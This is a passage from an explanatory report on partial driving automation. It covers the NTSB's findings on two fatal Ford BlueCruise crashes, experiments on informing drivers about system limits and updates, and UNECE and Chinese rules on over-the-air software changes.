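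The car's AEB was on but did not request braking. The module that should have recorded what the forward sensors detected saved no data about the crash, so it is unknown whether they detected the Honda.

The NTSB found that the crash probably happened because the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation, and relied too much on BlueCruise, so he failed to respond. It said the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash, as did where the Honda had stopped.

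### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. Police said the Prius had broken down and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. Both men died. One was standing beside the Elantra, and the other was getting out of it.

The Mach-E was going 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in a work zone with a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). The work zone did not end hands-free driving, because the lanes were still wide enough for BlueCruise. The car's records give this sequence:

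| Time before impact | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| 1 min 53 s | Driver looking away at 77 mph (124 km/h), with BlueCruise available but not engaged |
| 1 min 43 s | Hands-required mode |
| 1 min 26 s | Hands-free mode |
| 26 s | Warning to look at the road |
| 23 s | Driver's eyes back on the road |
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | A moving vehicle ahead, probably one that had just swerved round the Elantra |
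| 0.4 s | A stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5 |
| Last 0.2 s | The system requests a collision warning |

AEB needed a confidence of 5 to brake. It was on, but it never requested braking.

For the last five seconds, the monitoring system recorded the driver as looking at the road. A photograph from its camera shows her facing forward and holding a dark object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car. When he looked at a phone held there, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

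The driver had also been drinking. About three and a half hours after the crash, a hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre in her blood serum. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided by 1.2 and added back what her body would have broken down since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 grams an hour:

- Low estimate: 0.126 / 1.2 + 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.14
- High estimate: 0.126 / 1.2 + 3.5 × 0.025 ≈ 0.19

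Pennsylvania presumes impairment at a blood alcohol level of 0.08. A test also found cannabis, which may have made the impairment worse. Police charged the driver with vehicular homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, according to The Wall Street Journal.

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, together with distraction caused by her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Her speed and Ford's failure to link BlueCruise properly to its speed-limit function also contributed. At 45 mph, she could have seen the Elantra for nearly eight seconds instead of about five, and automatic emergency braking would have been more likely to work.

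Intelligent ACC lets drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit it detects. The NTSB inferred that it was off because 72 mph is above the 65 mph maximum it would have allowed under the work zone's 45 mph limit. But the car's map still gave the old limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph. The inference holds only if the camera had read the work-zone signs. It probably had, since the signs were clearly visible, but the car didn't record the limit it had detected or whether Intelligent ACC was on.

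### Overreliance, impairment or mode confusion

The NTSB did not name mode confusion as a cause of either crash. Confusing the two BlueCruise modes would not explain the crashes, because the driver has to watch the road in both. The San Antonio driver also seems to have kept track of which mode was active, since he quickly put a hand on the wheel both times the car prompted him to.

He may still have been wrong about how the car would respond to a stopped vehicle. The NTSB ruled out inexperience because he had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles (18,000 km) and shown knowledge of BlueCruise when he spoke to Ford. This is good evidence that he knew how to use the system, but weaker evidence that he knew about a limit Ford had left out of the manual. Carney and colleagues found that owners can be confident about ACC and still not know its limits.

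Overreliance and mode confusion can also occur together. A driver who believes the car will brake for anything ahead has a reason to study the map for longer. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues in which some drivers saw a hazard coming but expected the automation to deal with it. The San Antonio driver declined an NTSB interview, so there is no direct evidence of what he expected. Walter Huang's crash suggests that knowing the system's limit might not have prevented this one.

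In the Philadelphia crash, the driver's impairment is a strong explanation by itself. She was also looking away at 77 mph before she engaged BlueCruise, so hands-free driving did not start her inattention. If she held the phone where she did to avoid warnings, as the NTSB thinks likely, she knew the car required her to watch the road and was misusing the system.

The Philadelphia driver told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no more than 64 mph. This could mean that she thought BlueCruise was more capable than it was, but her statement is weak evidence, like the Katy driver's, and she was also impaired. The NTSB states that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash. Its evidence does not support that conclusion for Philadelphia, because it could not determine how much experience the driver had with the car.

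Impairment can also lead to overreliance. According to Spotlight PA (2026), NTSB board members were concerned that people who have taken alcohol or drugs seem to believe driver assistance can help them drive. These people may know which mode is active but dangerously overestimate its ability to compensate for their impairment.

### Recommendations and open investigations

The NTSB made six new recommendations on 31 March 2026. It asked NHTSA to require three things of new cars with partial automation:

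- Driver monitoring that adds up short glances and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it.
- Records of whether the automation was available and active, what warnings it gave and which faults occurred.
- A data link that notifies the manufacturer of serious crashes.

It asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring in the same way, to let BlueCruise run only when AEB is on, and to limit speeding more strictly. In the sixth recommendation, it asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing partial automation. Fortune (2026) notes that most of the concerns apply to other manufacturers' systems too.

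None of the six is a request for Ford to tell owners about the 65 mph limit. The NTSB considers warnings and instructions of limited use against inattention and prefers designs that keep drivers involved. The crashes support that view, since both drivers had recently received warnings. But better monitoring would not correct a driver who is watching the road and waits too long to brake because the car has always braked before.

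Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration", according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. Shepardson reported that NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending at the end of March 2026 and had said it would review the recommendations. The agency had earlier said that the system's limits in detecting stationary vehicles at night and at motorway speed appeared to have contributed to the crashes. NHTSA has also received more than 2,000 reports of problems with Ford's driver assistance. By Ford's count, about three dozen of these involved crashes, nine of them with the hands-free system.

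Crash counts are a poor basis for comparing BlueCruise with other systems because manufacturers learn of crashes in different ways. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes or similar incidents to NHTSA under its rules for partial automation, while Tesla reported 2,439. Tesla learns of most of its crashes from data the cars transmit. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

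### What an update could change

Ford has changed at least one rule since BlueCruise version 1.0, which the crash cars had. From version 1.4 on, drivers can use BlueCruise only with AEB switched on, according to ArcaMax. This would have made no difference in either crash, because AEB was already on. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version, Shepardson reported.

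The design that the NTSB describes suggests which other limits Ford could change in software, and what an owner would notice:

| Limit in the crash cars | Could software change it? | What an owner would notice |
|---|---|---|
| No slowing for stationary vehicles above 65 mph | Yes, but with more false braking unless detection improves | Probably nothing until the car met one |
| A 0.2-second glance restarts the warning timer | Yes | More warnings |
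| Cruising up to 20 mph above the speed limit with Intelligent ACC | Yes | A lower maximum setting |
| Hands-free driving in work zones | Yes, if the car can recognise them | A request to hold the wheel |
| A phone above the steering wheel counts as the road | Perhaps, though the camera's position makes it difficult | Warnings while holding a phone |

The NTSB's recommendations about Ford's design applied to new vehicles, so Ford could follow them without updating the cars already on the road. Two Mach-Es from the same year could behave differently if one still had version 1.0 and the other had 1.4. Someone who switched between them would soon discover that BlueCruise was unavailable with AEB off.

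A change to the 65 mph limit would be much harder to discover. The hands-free icon could stay the same, and the manual would need no correction because it never mentioned the limit. If Ford lowered the limit to reduce false braking, drivers who had seen the car slow for a stationary vehicle at 60 mph could rely on it to do so again when it no longer would. A release note about "smoother cruise control" would not warn them, because they would need to know the old limit, the new one and what the car will no longer brake for.

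## Tests of ways to keep drivers informed

A release note helps only a driver who reads it, remembers it and recognises the situation when it comes up. Researchers have tested other ways to keep drivers informed, such as displays of the system's limits, warning sounds and a tutor that talks the driver through each function. The systems in these experiments behaved the same way throughout, so we can only infer how well these methods would work after an update.

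### Descriptions and explanations before the drive

A short description of a driver-assistance system can change how people drive. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) gave 96 people in Virginia one of two descriptions of the steering assistance in a modified Infiniti Q50. They warned some participants of trouble in bends and where lane markings were worn, and told the others that the car would handle most bends and struggle only with worn markings. They also set the steering to a lower or higher ability, so the description did not match the car in two of the four groups.

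The participants first drove 36 miles (58 km) on public roads. They then drove 12 runs on a test track at 40 mph (64 km/h), during which they texted, watched videos or had no other task. On the seventh run, each driver faced one of two hazards without a warning. Either a safety driver in the back seat used a concealed steering wheel to move the car over the lane line, or the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed a slower one.

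On the public roads, drivers who had read the more promising account were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whichever steering their car had. But neither the account nor the steering's ability significantly affected how quickly the surprise on the track was resolved. In 13 cases the driver had not reacted when the experimenter stepped in after six seconds. Several drivers who faced the slower vehicle were watching the road but did not brake, because they wanted to "see what the car would do".

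The mismatched groups roughly model an unexplained update. A driver who expects more than the car can do is like an owner whose car became worse overnight. If the comparison holds, the wrong expectation would first affect what drivers do with their hands and only later, if at all, slow their reactions. The experiment probably understates the problem, because these participants had only read about a better system and had not relied on one for months.

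The surprise had a clearer effect than the accounts. Afterwards, drivers in all groups kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, even though the researchers had told them no further surprise was planned. Their reported trust hardly changed, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the change in their behavior.

An advance explanation can also reduce the loss of trust after a failure. In a simulator experiment at Ulm University, 47 people used a Level 3 system that sometimes failed and stopped at the roadside. Beforehand, researchers told about half of them that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors, and had them practise such a stop. They told the others only that the car had a safe mode.

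| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Before the failure | Just after | Later in the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Explanation and practice (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The dip was significant in the first group but not in the second, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two dips. The design also cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice. Steady trust is only good if it was justified. After an update, a driver who has learned to attribute odd behaviour to reflections might dismiss a new fault as the old one.

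No published experiment seems to have given drivers release notes and then measured how they drove. Results for other written descriptions suggest that a note listing only improvements, like Tesla's for version 15, could lead drivers to take their hands off the wheel, as the promising account did in Virginia. A note that lists new limits would be more useful, but Beggiato's simulator drivers tended to forget warnings about problems they never met. A driver who reads about a limit in March may have forgotten it by the time they first encounter it in October.

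### A tutor that teaches during the drive

An in-car tutor tries to solve this by giving the information when the driver needs it. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor*, built one for a driving simulator at the University of Twente. It worked in four steps:

1. On a quiet, straight road, a recorded voice explained one function and its limits, with pictures projected on the windscreen.
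2. The driver tried the function.
3. As a difficult situation approached, the tutor reminded the driver of the limit that applied, for example that the cameras work poorly in fog. It never told the driver whether to switch the automation off.
4. Once the road was quiet again, the tutor explained whether the driver's choice had been right.

Messages were shorter in complex traffic than in easy traffic. A researcher triggered the feedback by hand, so the prototype did not yet have to assess the driver's performance.

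Nineteen people drove with the tutor, and 19 others spent ten minutes reading a brochure with the same facts before driving. The automation could not handle five of the ten scenarios in the first session. The second session followed after a ten-minute break and the third after two weeks, both without the tutor. Only 11 people from each group came back for the third session.

| Number of cases | Brochure | Tutor |
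|---|---|---|
| Automation left on when unsafe, session 1 | 27 | 13 |
| Automation left on when unsafe, session 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Automation left on when unsafe, session 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Automation off when it could have coped, session 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Collisions, all sessions | 39 | 26 |

In the first session, the brochure group relied on the automation in 28 per cent of the unsafe situations and the tutor group in 14 per cent. The tutor group also took over earlier. In the fog scenario, they took over an average of 11.3 seconds before a possible collision, compared with 3.5 seconds for the brochure group.

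Much of this advantage may come from the reminders. A driver who has just heard that the cameras work poorly in fog can switch off the automation without having learned anything. The later sessions are a better test of learning, but the differences in unsafe reliance in those sessions were too small to be significant on their own. Over all three sessions combined, the brochure group's odds of unsafe rather than correct reliance were about 1.8 times the tutor group's (95 per cent confidence interval 1.06 to 3.02). The number of collisions did not differ significantly between the groups in any session.

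After two weeks, the tutor group switched off the automation in 34 per cent of the situations it could have handled, compared with 16 per cent for the brochure group. Boelhouwer and colleagues describe this as a degree of under-trust. It is less dangerous than taking over too seldom, which could lead a driver to hit a pedestrian, but it makes the drive less comfortable. A driver who distrusts the system may also stop using it and learn nothing more about it.

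The participants were students and staff with an average age of 27, and only seven had used ACC before. They could switch the automation off with a button but not by braking or steering, so the experiment removed the overrides that cause much of the mode confusion in real cars.

Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could add each over-the-air update to the tutor, but they did not test this. The idea is attractive because the tutor could wait until the car approached a situation in which the new version behaves differently. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) mention in *Mind Over Matter* the objection that driver training suits beginners and does little for people whose cars keep changing. A tutor that came with the update would partly answer this objection. The manufacturer would still have to know which situations to mention, and that is hard to work out when the update contains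 a retrained neural network.

### Displays that show the system's limits

Instead of teaching drivers the limits, a car can show them how close it is to one. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (2023), tested such a display in a simulator with 40 drivers aged 39 to 65. Each person drove in three sessions over three weeks. One group had an ordinary display that showed which functions were on. The other had the same display with several additions:

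- A cloud appeared at the edge of the instrument panel, yellow when the system neared a limit and red when it was about to reach it.
- A message gave the reason and the remedy, such as a sharp bend and a speed to slow down to.
- Two falling notes sounded when the car stopped steering, and three when it also stopped controlling speed.
- The steering wheel became stiffer while automatic steering was on, and jerked three times when it stopped.

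The researchers reported several results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> divided by the typical spread *s* within the groups:

*d* = (*M*<sub>1</sub> − *M*<sub>2</sub>) / *s*

With the richer interface, drivers better understood that the system could not handle every bend (*d* = 0.60) and that ACC could not always slow down enough behind slow traffic (*d* = 0.57). They also looked at the instrument panel more before bends where the steering would cut out (*d* = 0.76). Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

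The average answer about slow traffic rose only from 2.0 to 3.8 on a scale from 0 (fully wrong) to 10 (fully right), so drivers with the richer interface still leaned towards the wrong answer. The researchers asked 12 such questions and found an effect of the interface on two. If the interface had made no difference and the answers were independent, two or more results would still look significant about 12 per cent of the time.

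Drivers with the richer interface knew more about the system's limits in bends and traffic jams, but they drove no better there after the automation stopped. In fog they kept about 14 centimetres closer to the middle of the lane (*d* = 0.65), but knew no more about the limit than the other group. One possible reason is that the fog warnings lasted only about three seconds, which may be long enough for drivers to react but too short for them to learn anything. The group with the richer interface also reported a higher workload (*d* = 0.74), though both groups' ratings were low.

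Trust grew more in the group that saw more of the system's limits. This may be appropriate, since drivers have better grounds to rely on a car between announcements if it announces its limits. But the drivers may also have begun to rely on the announcements, which would be dangerous when the car fails to detect that it has reached a limit, as can happen with Tesla's cameras in fog or glare.

None of the limits changed during the three weeks. Yet a display like this could stay correct after an update, which no manual or training course can do by itself. Take the limit in bends. A car travelling at speed *v* through a bend of radius *R* has a sideways acceleration of

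*a* = *v*² / *R*

If the steering can handle at most *a*<sub>max</sub>, the highest speed for that bend is

*v*<sub>max</sub> = √(*a*<sub>max</sub> · *R*)

For a bend with a radius of 250 metres and an invented limit of 3 metres per second squared, this gives a highest speed of 99 km/h. If an update lowers the limit to 2.5, the highest speed falls to 90 km/h. A display that calculates its advice from the current limit then tells the driver to slow down further, so the driver gets the right advice without having heard of the update.

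This works because the limit is a number that engineers chose. A network trained end to end stores no such limit for the bends it can handle, so the display would need a separate estimate of how likely the network is to fail. Engineers would have to retest that estimate with each new version, or the display could become outdated.

### Sound, touch and light for mode changes

Cars on sale have often given only a faint signal when automatic steering stops. Carsten and Martens describe a Volvo S90 and a Mercedes E-Class in which a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey, sometimes without a sound. A driver who is watching the road, as the system requires, will notice only by chance or when the car drifts. Some cars sounded a warning, but only if the driver was not holding the wheel. Carsten and Martens argue that drivers should be able to tell with one short glance whether a function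 is on, and that an interface should rely on reflexes as far as possible because reasoning takes longer.

Sounds and vibrations reach a driver who is looking elsewhere, as McGee was in Key Largo. Lights at the edge of the driver's vision are a quieter alternative. Monsaingeon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pulsing lights, changing colours and gradual displays of the automation's uncertainty helped drivers to anticipate a handover and take over faster.

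Their own experiment provides weaker evidence about these cues, because the drivers got the notes, the jerks and the cloud together. Any benefit could have come from any one of them, and a useful sound could have hidden harm from a distracting cloud. They point out that Seppelt and Lee found an advantage in traffic jams with a continuous sound. The notes in this experiment played only after the system had reached its limit, which may have been too late to help with braking.

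A cue of this kind signals that control has passed between the driver and the car, but not that the system has shortened its learned following distance. A designer could add a sound that means "this function now works differently", but the driver would still need to know what had changed. The cues must also keep the same meaning across updates, or the driver will react to them as the old version required.

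### A clearer display that did not prevent errors

The evidence that casts the most doubt on displays comes from a Volvo-supported road study near Gothenburg. Novakazi and colleagues had 16 people drive a modified Volvo XC90 for about 45 minutes. All owned cars with ACC, and none normally drove a Volvo. The car had a real Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, and a simulated Level 3 system, in which a person hidden in the back drove the car. The researchers explained beforehand that drivers could use Level 3 only when the car offered it, in flowing traffic at up to 80 km/h.

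Halfway through, the researchers changed the display. One version showed only the most important information for each mode, and an earlier study had found that it could confuse people. The other was a redesign with clearer prompts about what the car could do and what the driver still had to do. The researchers held half an hour of interviews after the drive.

| Errors | Earlier display | Redesigned display |
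|---|---|---|
| Omissions (failing to do what the car asked) | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong or unnecessary actions | 19 | 18 |
| Mode confusion | 10 | 15 |

Both omissions happened when the Level 3 system asked the driver to take over. The drivers adjusted their hands on the wheel but did not press the buttons that would have returned control to them. Wrong actions included trying to start Level 3 where it was not available. One participant expected it to work in the city because of what they had read about such systems. Mode confusion led some people to let go of the wheel in Level 2 and others to keep steering and watching the road in Level 3. The second error is harmless in itself but defeats the purpose of the system.

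The counts are not enough to show that the redesign made things worse. Five people accounted for all 37 wrong actions and eight for all 25 cases of mode confusion, so one driver who kept making errors could change the result. Novakazi and colleagues wanted to know whether errors would persist with a better display, and most kinds did, but they did not set out to compare the displays directly.

The researchers then used video, drivers' comments at the wheel and the interviews to trace each error to one main source. They attributed 28 of the 64 errors to misunderstanding what the systems were for, 13 to experience with other cars, 12 to expectations from the media and elsewhere, and 11 to too much trust in certain situations. They concluded from this that preconceptions matter more than the display.

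The case that drivers' preconceptions caused the errors is good for wrong actions, since 35 of the 37 came from earlier experience, media expectations or misplaced trust. It is weaker for mode confusion. In 24 of the 25 cases, drivers misunderstood what the two systems were for, which can happen without any preconception if the briefing and the display don't make the difference clear. The redesign was also only one attempt, and another display might do better. For the omissions, Novakazi and colleagues themselves suggest changing the display to tell the driver to press the button as well as hold the wheel.

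Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that a message will correct a driver's beliefs. Some participants treated the car like the one they had at home, even though they had received an explanation that same day. Owners may well treat a new software version like the old one, especially since the car looks the same.

### Previewing a new version

A manufacturer could let drivers see how a new version would behave on their own roads before it takes control. The car might install the update but keep driving with the old version for a week, while the display marks the places where the new one would have slowed down earlier or taken a different line. Alternatively, the car could replay a few familiar junctions on the screen while parked.

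Research on previews has covered the car's next manoeuvre, such as a lane change, but no published study seems to have tested a preview of a software update with drivers. A comparison of the current and updated versions would also be reliable only until they first act differently.

In a fairly simple test, drivers could practise with one version of the system over several sessions, then switch to another that fails in a few new places. One group would get a preview, another a release note and a third nothing. Researchers could then count how many of the new failures each group caught. The same design would work for every remedy in the table below and would fill the largest gap in the evidence.

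| Remedy | Main test | Result | Did the system change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance explanation | 47 people, simulator | Trust did not dip after a failure | No |
| In-car tutor | 38 people, simulator | Half as much unsafe reliance while the tutor was active | No |
| Limit display with sound and touch | 40 people, simulator | Some better knowledge, better steering only in fog | No |
| Redesigned mode display | 16 people, road | Most kinds of error persisted | No |
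| Release notes and previews | None found | Unknown | Not applicable |

### Announce, ask or limit

Microsoft's guidelines for human-AI interaction recommend that designers adapt systems cautiously, limit disruptive changes when they update a system or it learns, and notify users when it gains or changes abilities. The guidelines cover AI products in general, so they are a sensible starting point for cars but not a tested solution.

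The two pieces of advice can pull against each other. A cruise control that shortens its gap by a hundredth of a second a day is adapting very cautiously, but no single step is worth a message. The car could get round this by comparing the present gap with the one it last announced. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be the announced gap, *T* the current one and *h* a threshold. The car sends a message when

|*T* − *T*<sub>0</sub>| ≥ *h*

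and then sets *T*<sub>0</sub> to the new value. If the gap shrinks from 2.0 to 1.4 seconds over 60 days and *h* is 0.2 seconds, the driver gets three messages instead of 60 or none. Between messages, the driver's idea of the gap is never wrong by more than about six metres at 110 km/h, provided that the driver notices each message. Hyundai's two-second message announces the learned style but not how far it has moved.

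Designers have three broad choices, which they can also combine.

| | Announce each change | Ask for consent first | Limit what may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board learning | Message once the change adds up | The car proposes a new setting | A fixed range, such as a minimum gap |
| Fleet learning | Notice with the update | The owner can keep the old version | Tests that block new failures |
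| What the driver must do | Notice and remember | Understand and decide | Nothing |
| Main weakness | Messages pile up | People agree out of habit | Some improvements arrive late or never |

Announcing changes leaves engineers free to improve the system but puts most of the work on the driver. Drivers would probably welcome the announcements, because too little information was the most common complaint in the simulator study by Schwager and colleagues.

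When the system asks first, nothing changes until the driver responds. This works well for a single setting. A driver can easily answer "You usually keep a shorter gap than the car does. Should it follow more closely?" and will probably remember the answer. Meaningful consent to a retrained network is much harder to give, because the owner can't know which bends or obstacles it will handle differently. An owner who refuses may also miss the fix for a serious fault, and the person who agrees to a change may not be the next one to drive the car.

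Limiting what learning can change protects drivers who read nothing about the changes, including those who borrow the car. For on-board learning, the manufacturer can restrict the car's behavior to a narrow range. For fleet learning, it can penalize new errors during retraining or refuse to release a version that fails in familiar situations. However, limits alone give drivers no notice of changes within the permitted range, so drivers may still be wrong about where in that range the car's current behavior falls.

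It would make sense to treat gains in safety or capability differently from losses. The car could lengthen its following distance without asking and then tell the driver, but ask before shortening it. A short notice would be enough if the car began to handle a new kind of obstacle. The manufacturer should try to keep the car from losing the ability to handle an obstacle it used to recognise and, if that fails, make sure the driver learns of the loss before the next drive. This rule assumes that engineers know which changes are losses.

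### The cost of too many messages

Every message competes with the road and with other messages for the driver's attention. At 110 km/h, a car travels 92 metres in the three seconds its driver spends reading a text. In the experiment by Monsaingeon and colleagues, the richer interface raised drivers' workload even though it dealt only with the system's limits that mattered at that moment. Messages about an update can usually be shown after the car is parked.

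Length is a problem even then. Suppose that an update changes 30 things, two of which make the car less capable somewhere, and that the owner reads the first five lines of the notes. If the order is random, the chance that the owner reads neither of the two is

(25/30) × (24/29) ≈ 69 per cent

The chance that a driver reads about both losses is about 2 per cent. Putting them at the top solves this with little or no drawback.

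Messages that seem to have no cause also reduce drivers' trust. Russell and colleagues describe a simulator study by Lees and Lee, who compared false collision alarms, which had no visible cause, with unnecessary ones, which responded to something real on the road that posed no danger. Drivers trusted a system with many unnecessary alarms as much as one that gave only correct alarms, but false alarms reduced their trust. By analogy, a notice about a change should probably come when the driver can see what it refers to, as the Twente tutor's reminders about fog did.

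Russell and colleagues review another simulator study, by Bliss and Acton, in which drivers whose alarms were right only half the time responded to them less often than drivers whose alarms were always right, but checked their mirrors more carefully before swerving and had fewer collisions. A driver whose car reliably announced every change might likewise learn to assume that silence means nothing has changed, which would make the first missed announcement more dangerous.

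### Detecting surprise from the driver's face

In 2026, researchers were working on detecting surprise from a driver's face. Many cars already have a camera pointed at the driver, so a car could in principle send fewer messages by giving an explanation only right after it does something that surprises the driver.

Software that explains the car's behaviour whenever the driver's face shows surprise could give many unnecessary explanations, because automation surprises are rare and faces move for many reasons. Suppose a driver has two automation surprises in 1,000 minutes, and the software recognises 80 per cent of them. Suppose it also detects surprise in 1 per cent of the other minutes, because of a passenger's remark or something on the radio. It would then be right about 1.6 times and wrong about 10 times, so roughly six out of seven explanations would be unnecessary.

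The method also works too late to help with the first event, and it misses the drivers who most need help. A driver looking at a phone shows no surprise when the car fails to slow down. A driver who is confused about the mode but has not yet noticed, as Degani was for most of ten miles, shows no surprise either.

The software might be more useful to the manufacturer than to the individual driver. Over 10,000 trips through one bend, the same 1 per cent error rate would produce about 100 false reports of surprise even if the car did nothing odd. If an update then surprised 1 per cent of the drivers, the total would rise to about 179, far more than chance variation would explain. Engineers could examine that bend and find a change their own tests had missed, although owners would have to accept that the car was sending data about their faces.

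## Rules on what drivers must be told when software changes

Carmakers can choose whether to use most of the methods in these experiments, but the law sets some minimum requirements. The most detailed ones come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations apply in the EU, Japan and many other countries. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers partial automation, and *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates. Both rely on type approval, in which a manufacturer must show a government authority that a model meets the rules before selling it.

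Regulation 156 took effect on 22 January 2021. The EU has applied it to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Governments received the draft of Regulation 171 on 22 March 2024 and had six months to object, according to a notice from the United Nations (2024). Regulation 171 took effect on 22 September 2024.

In November 2025, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a new version of Regulation 156 that revises the rules on software identification numbers, according to *UN R156* (2025), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Regulation 171 gained a second version in 2025. The forum adopted a third in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It should take effect around the start of 2027.

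The representatives of Norway and China raised concerns about the third version, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025). Norway's representative welcomed its improvements to driver monitoring but warned that more hands-free driving and more manoeuvres started by the car could bring these systems too close to automated driving. China's representative questioned the frequent amendments and asked about the evidence.

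### What the car must show

The original version of Regulation 171 applies to systems that assist with both steering and speed for a sustained period, so it does not cover ACC alone. It also does not cover many systems that combine ACC with lane keeping and whose steering was approved under an older regulation. Cars approved under a later version of Regulation 171 may have to meet different requirements.

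UNECE defines four states for the system:

- **Off:** it cannot assist.
- **Active:** it is within its limits and assisting.
- **Passive:** it is on but not assisting, although nothing prevents it from starting.
- **Inactive:** it is on but cannot start, for instance because the car is outside the system's limits.

The car must show when the system is active and, where applicable, when it is on stand-by, meaning either passive or inactive. It must also notify the driver of failures, manoeuvres in progress, system limits reached or detected ahead, and any action the driver must take.

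UNECE sets common rules for how drivers override the system. In the manuals that Kim and colleagues compared, overrides differed between brands. Under the UNECE rules, if the driver brakes harder than the system, automatic speed control stays off until the driver restarts it with a separate action. If the driver accelerates harder than the system, the driver's input overrides speed control, which then resumes. Steering by hand overrides the automatic steering.

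The system may count as active during an override, so a display could show the active symbol while the driver's foot on the accelerator keeps the car from braking, as happened with George McGee in Key Largo. UNECE requires signals to be unambiguous and to encourage understanding of the system's state. An authority could interpret that as requiring a separate indication of the override, but no provision expressly requires one.

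### Mode awareness without a test of drivers

Manufacturers must "implement strategies to ensure mode awareness and avoid driver overreliance". They demonstrate this by meeting the detailed requirements for messages and driver monitoring, and do not have to show that ordinary drivers know which mode is active. A separate rule covers mode confusion between the system and others in the car, such as a Level 3 system, but does not mention confusion between old and new versions of the same system.

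van der Ploeg and colleagues trace mode confusion to three causes: misperceiving what a system is doing, not knowing how it works, and misjudging what that means for safety. The status display deals mainly with the first. For the second, manufacturers must provide free information in plain language about the system's abilities, limits, modes and overrides. Ford's failure to mention BlueCruise's 65 mph limit in the manual would be hard to reconcile with this rule if the same information were missing from a European car's materials. But UNECE acknowledges that neither the regulation nor an authority can guarantee that drivers will read or understand what they receive.

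Driver monitoring addresses the third cause indirectly, by requiring attention whatever the driver believes. Above 10 km/h, the longest permitted sequence for a driver who keeps looking away is:

| Time since looking away | What the car must do by then |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Make the request stronger, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control |
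| 18 seconds | Begin the procedure for an unresponsive driver, which brings the car to a stop |

UNECE requires a glance back at the road to last at least 0.2 seconds to count. The same threshold in Ford's design let the San Antonio driver keep restarting his warning timer. UNECE goes further than Ford's design by also requiring a strategy for repeated short glances away, but it leaves the details to the manufacturer.

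After the sale, manufacturers must report crashes that cause an injury needing medical help or set off an airbag, if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. At least once a year, they must also report the distance driven with the system on, how often it switched itself off, and how often drivers failed to respond. If the system changed significantly during the year, the report must cover each change separately.

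The required reports could reveal an update that causes more crashes. They could easily miss one that surprises drivers without causing crashes, because the required figures do not include sudden braking or steering by drivers. If drivers had to step in and brake twice as often after an update but always did so in time, the required figures might all stay the same. The reports also go to the authority, and no one is required to show them to drivers.

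### What an update notice must contain

For over-the-air updates, Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to make information available at two points. Before installation, the user must be able to find out:

- the purpose of the update
- any changes to the vehicle's functions
- how long installation should take
- which functions may be unavailable meanwhile
- any instructions for installing it safely

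Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded, what changed, and whether there are related changes to the manual.

These rules allow for a good notice but do not guarantee one. "Any changes" presumably includes changes for the worse, but UNECE does not require the manufacturer to list those separately or first. One notice can also cover a group of similar updates.

It is also unclear who must be informed. UNECE's definition of a vehicle user includes drivers, owners, authorised technicians and employees of the manufacturer, so the manufacturer could plausibly meet the requirement by informing only the owner. Someone who borrows the car the next morning would then get no notice of the change.

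The manufacturer must also have a process for checking whether an update affects anything covered by the car's type approval. It must consider whether the approval documents need changing, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether a changed function affects the approval. It must record the answers, including whether it asked an authority to approve the update.

The manufacturer is the first to judge its own update. An authority audits the company's process and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years, but it does not inspect every release. This lets a company fix a faulty radio without a new round of tests. It also means that a mistaken judgement about a braking change might be discovered only after drivers have the update.

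### China and the United States

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on approvals, recalls and over-the-air updates for connected cars. Manufacturers must file updates with the industry ministry before release. If an update changes approved technical parameters, they must also have the product approval changed. If an update repairs a safety defect, the recall rules apply. Companies must also describe the limits of driver assistance truthfully and not market it as automated driving.

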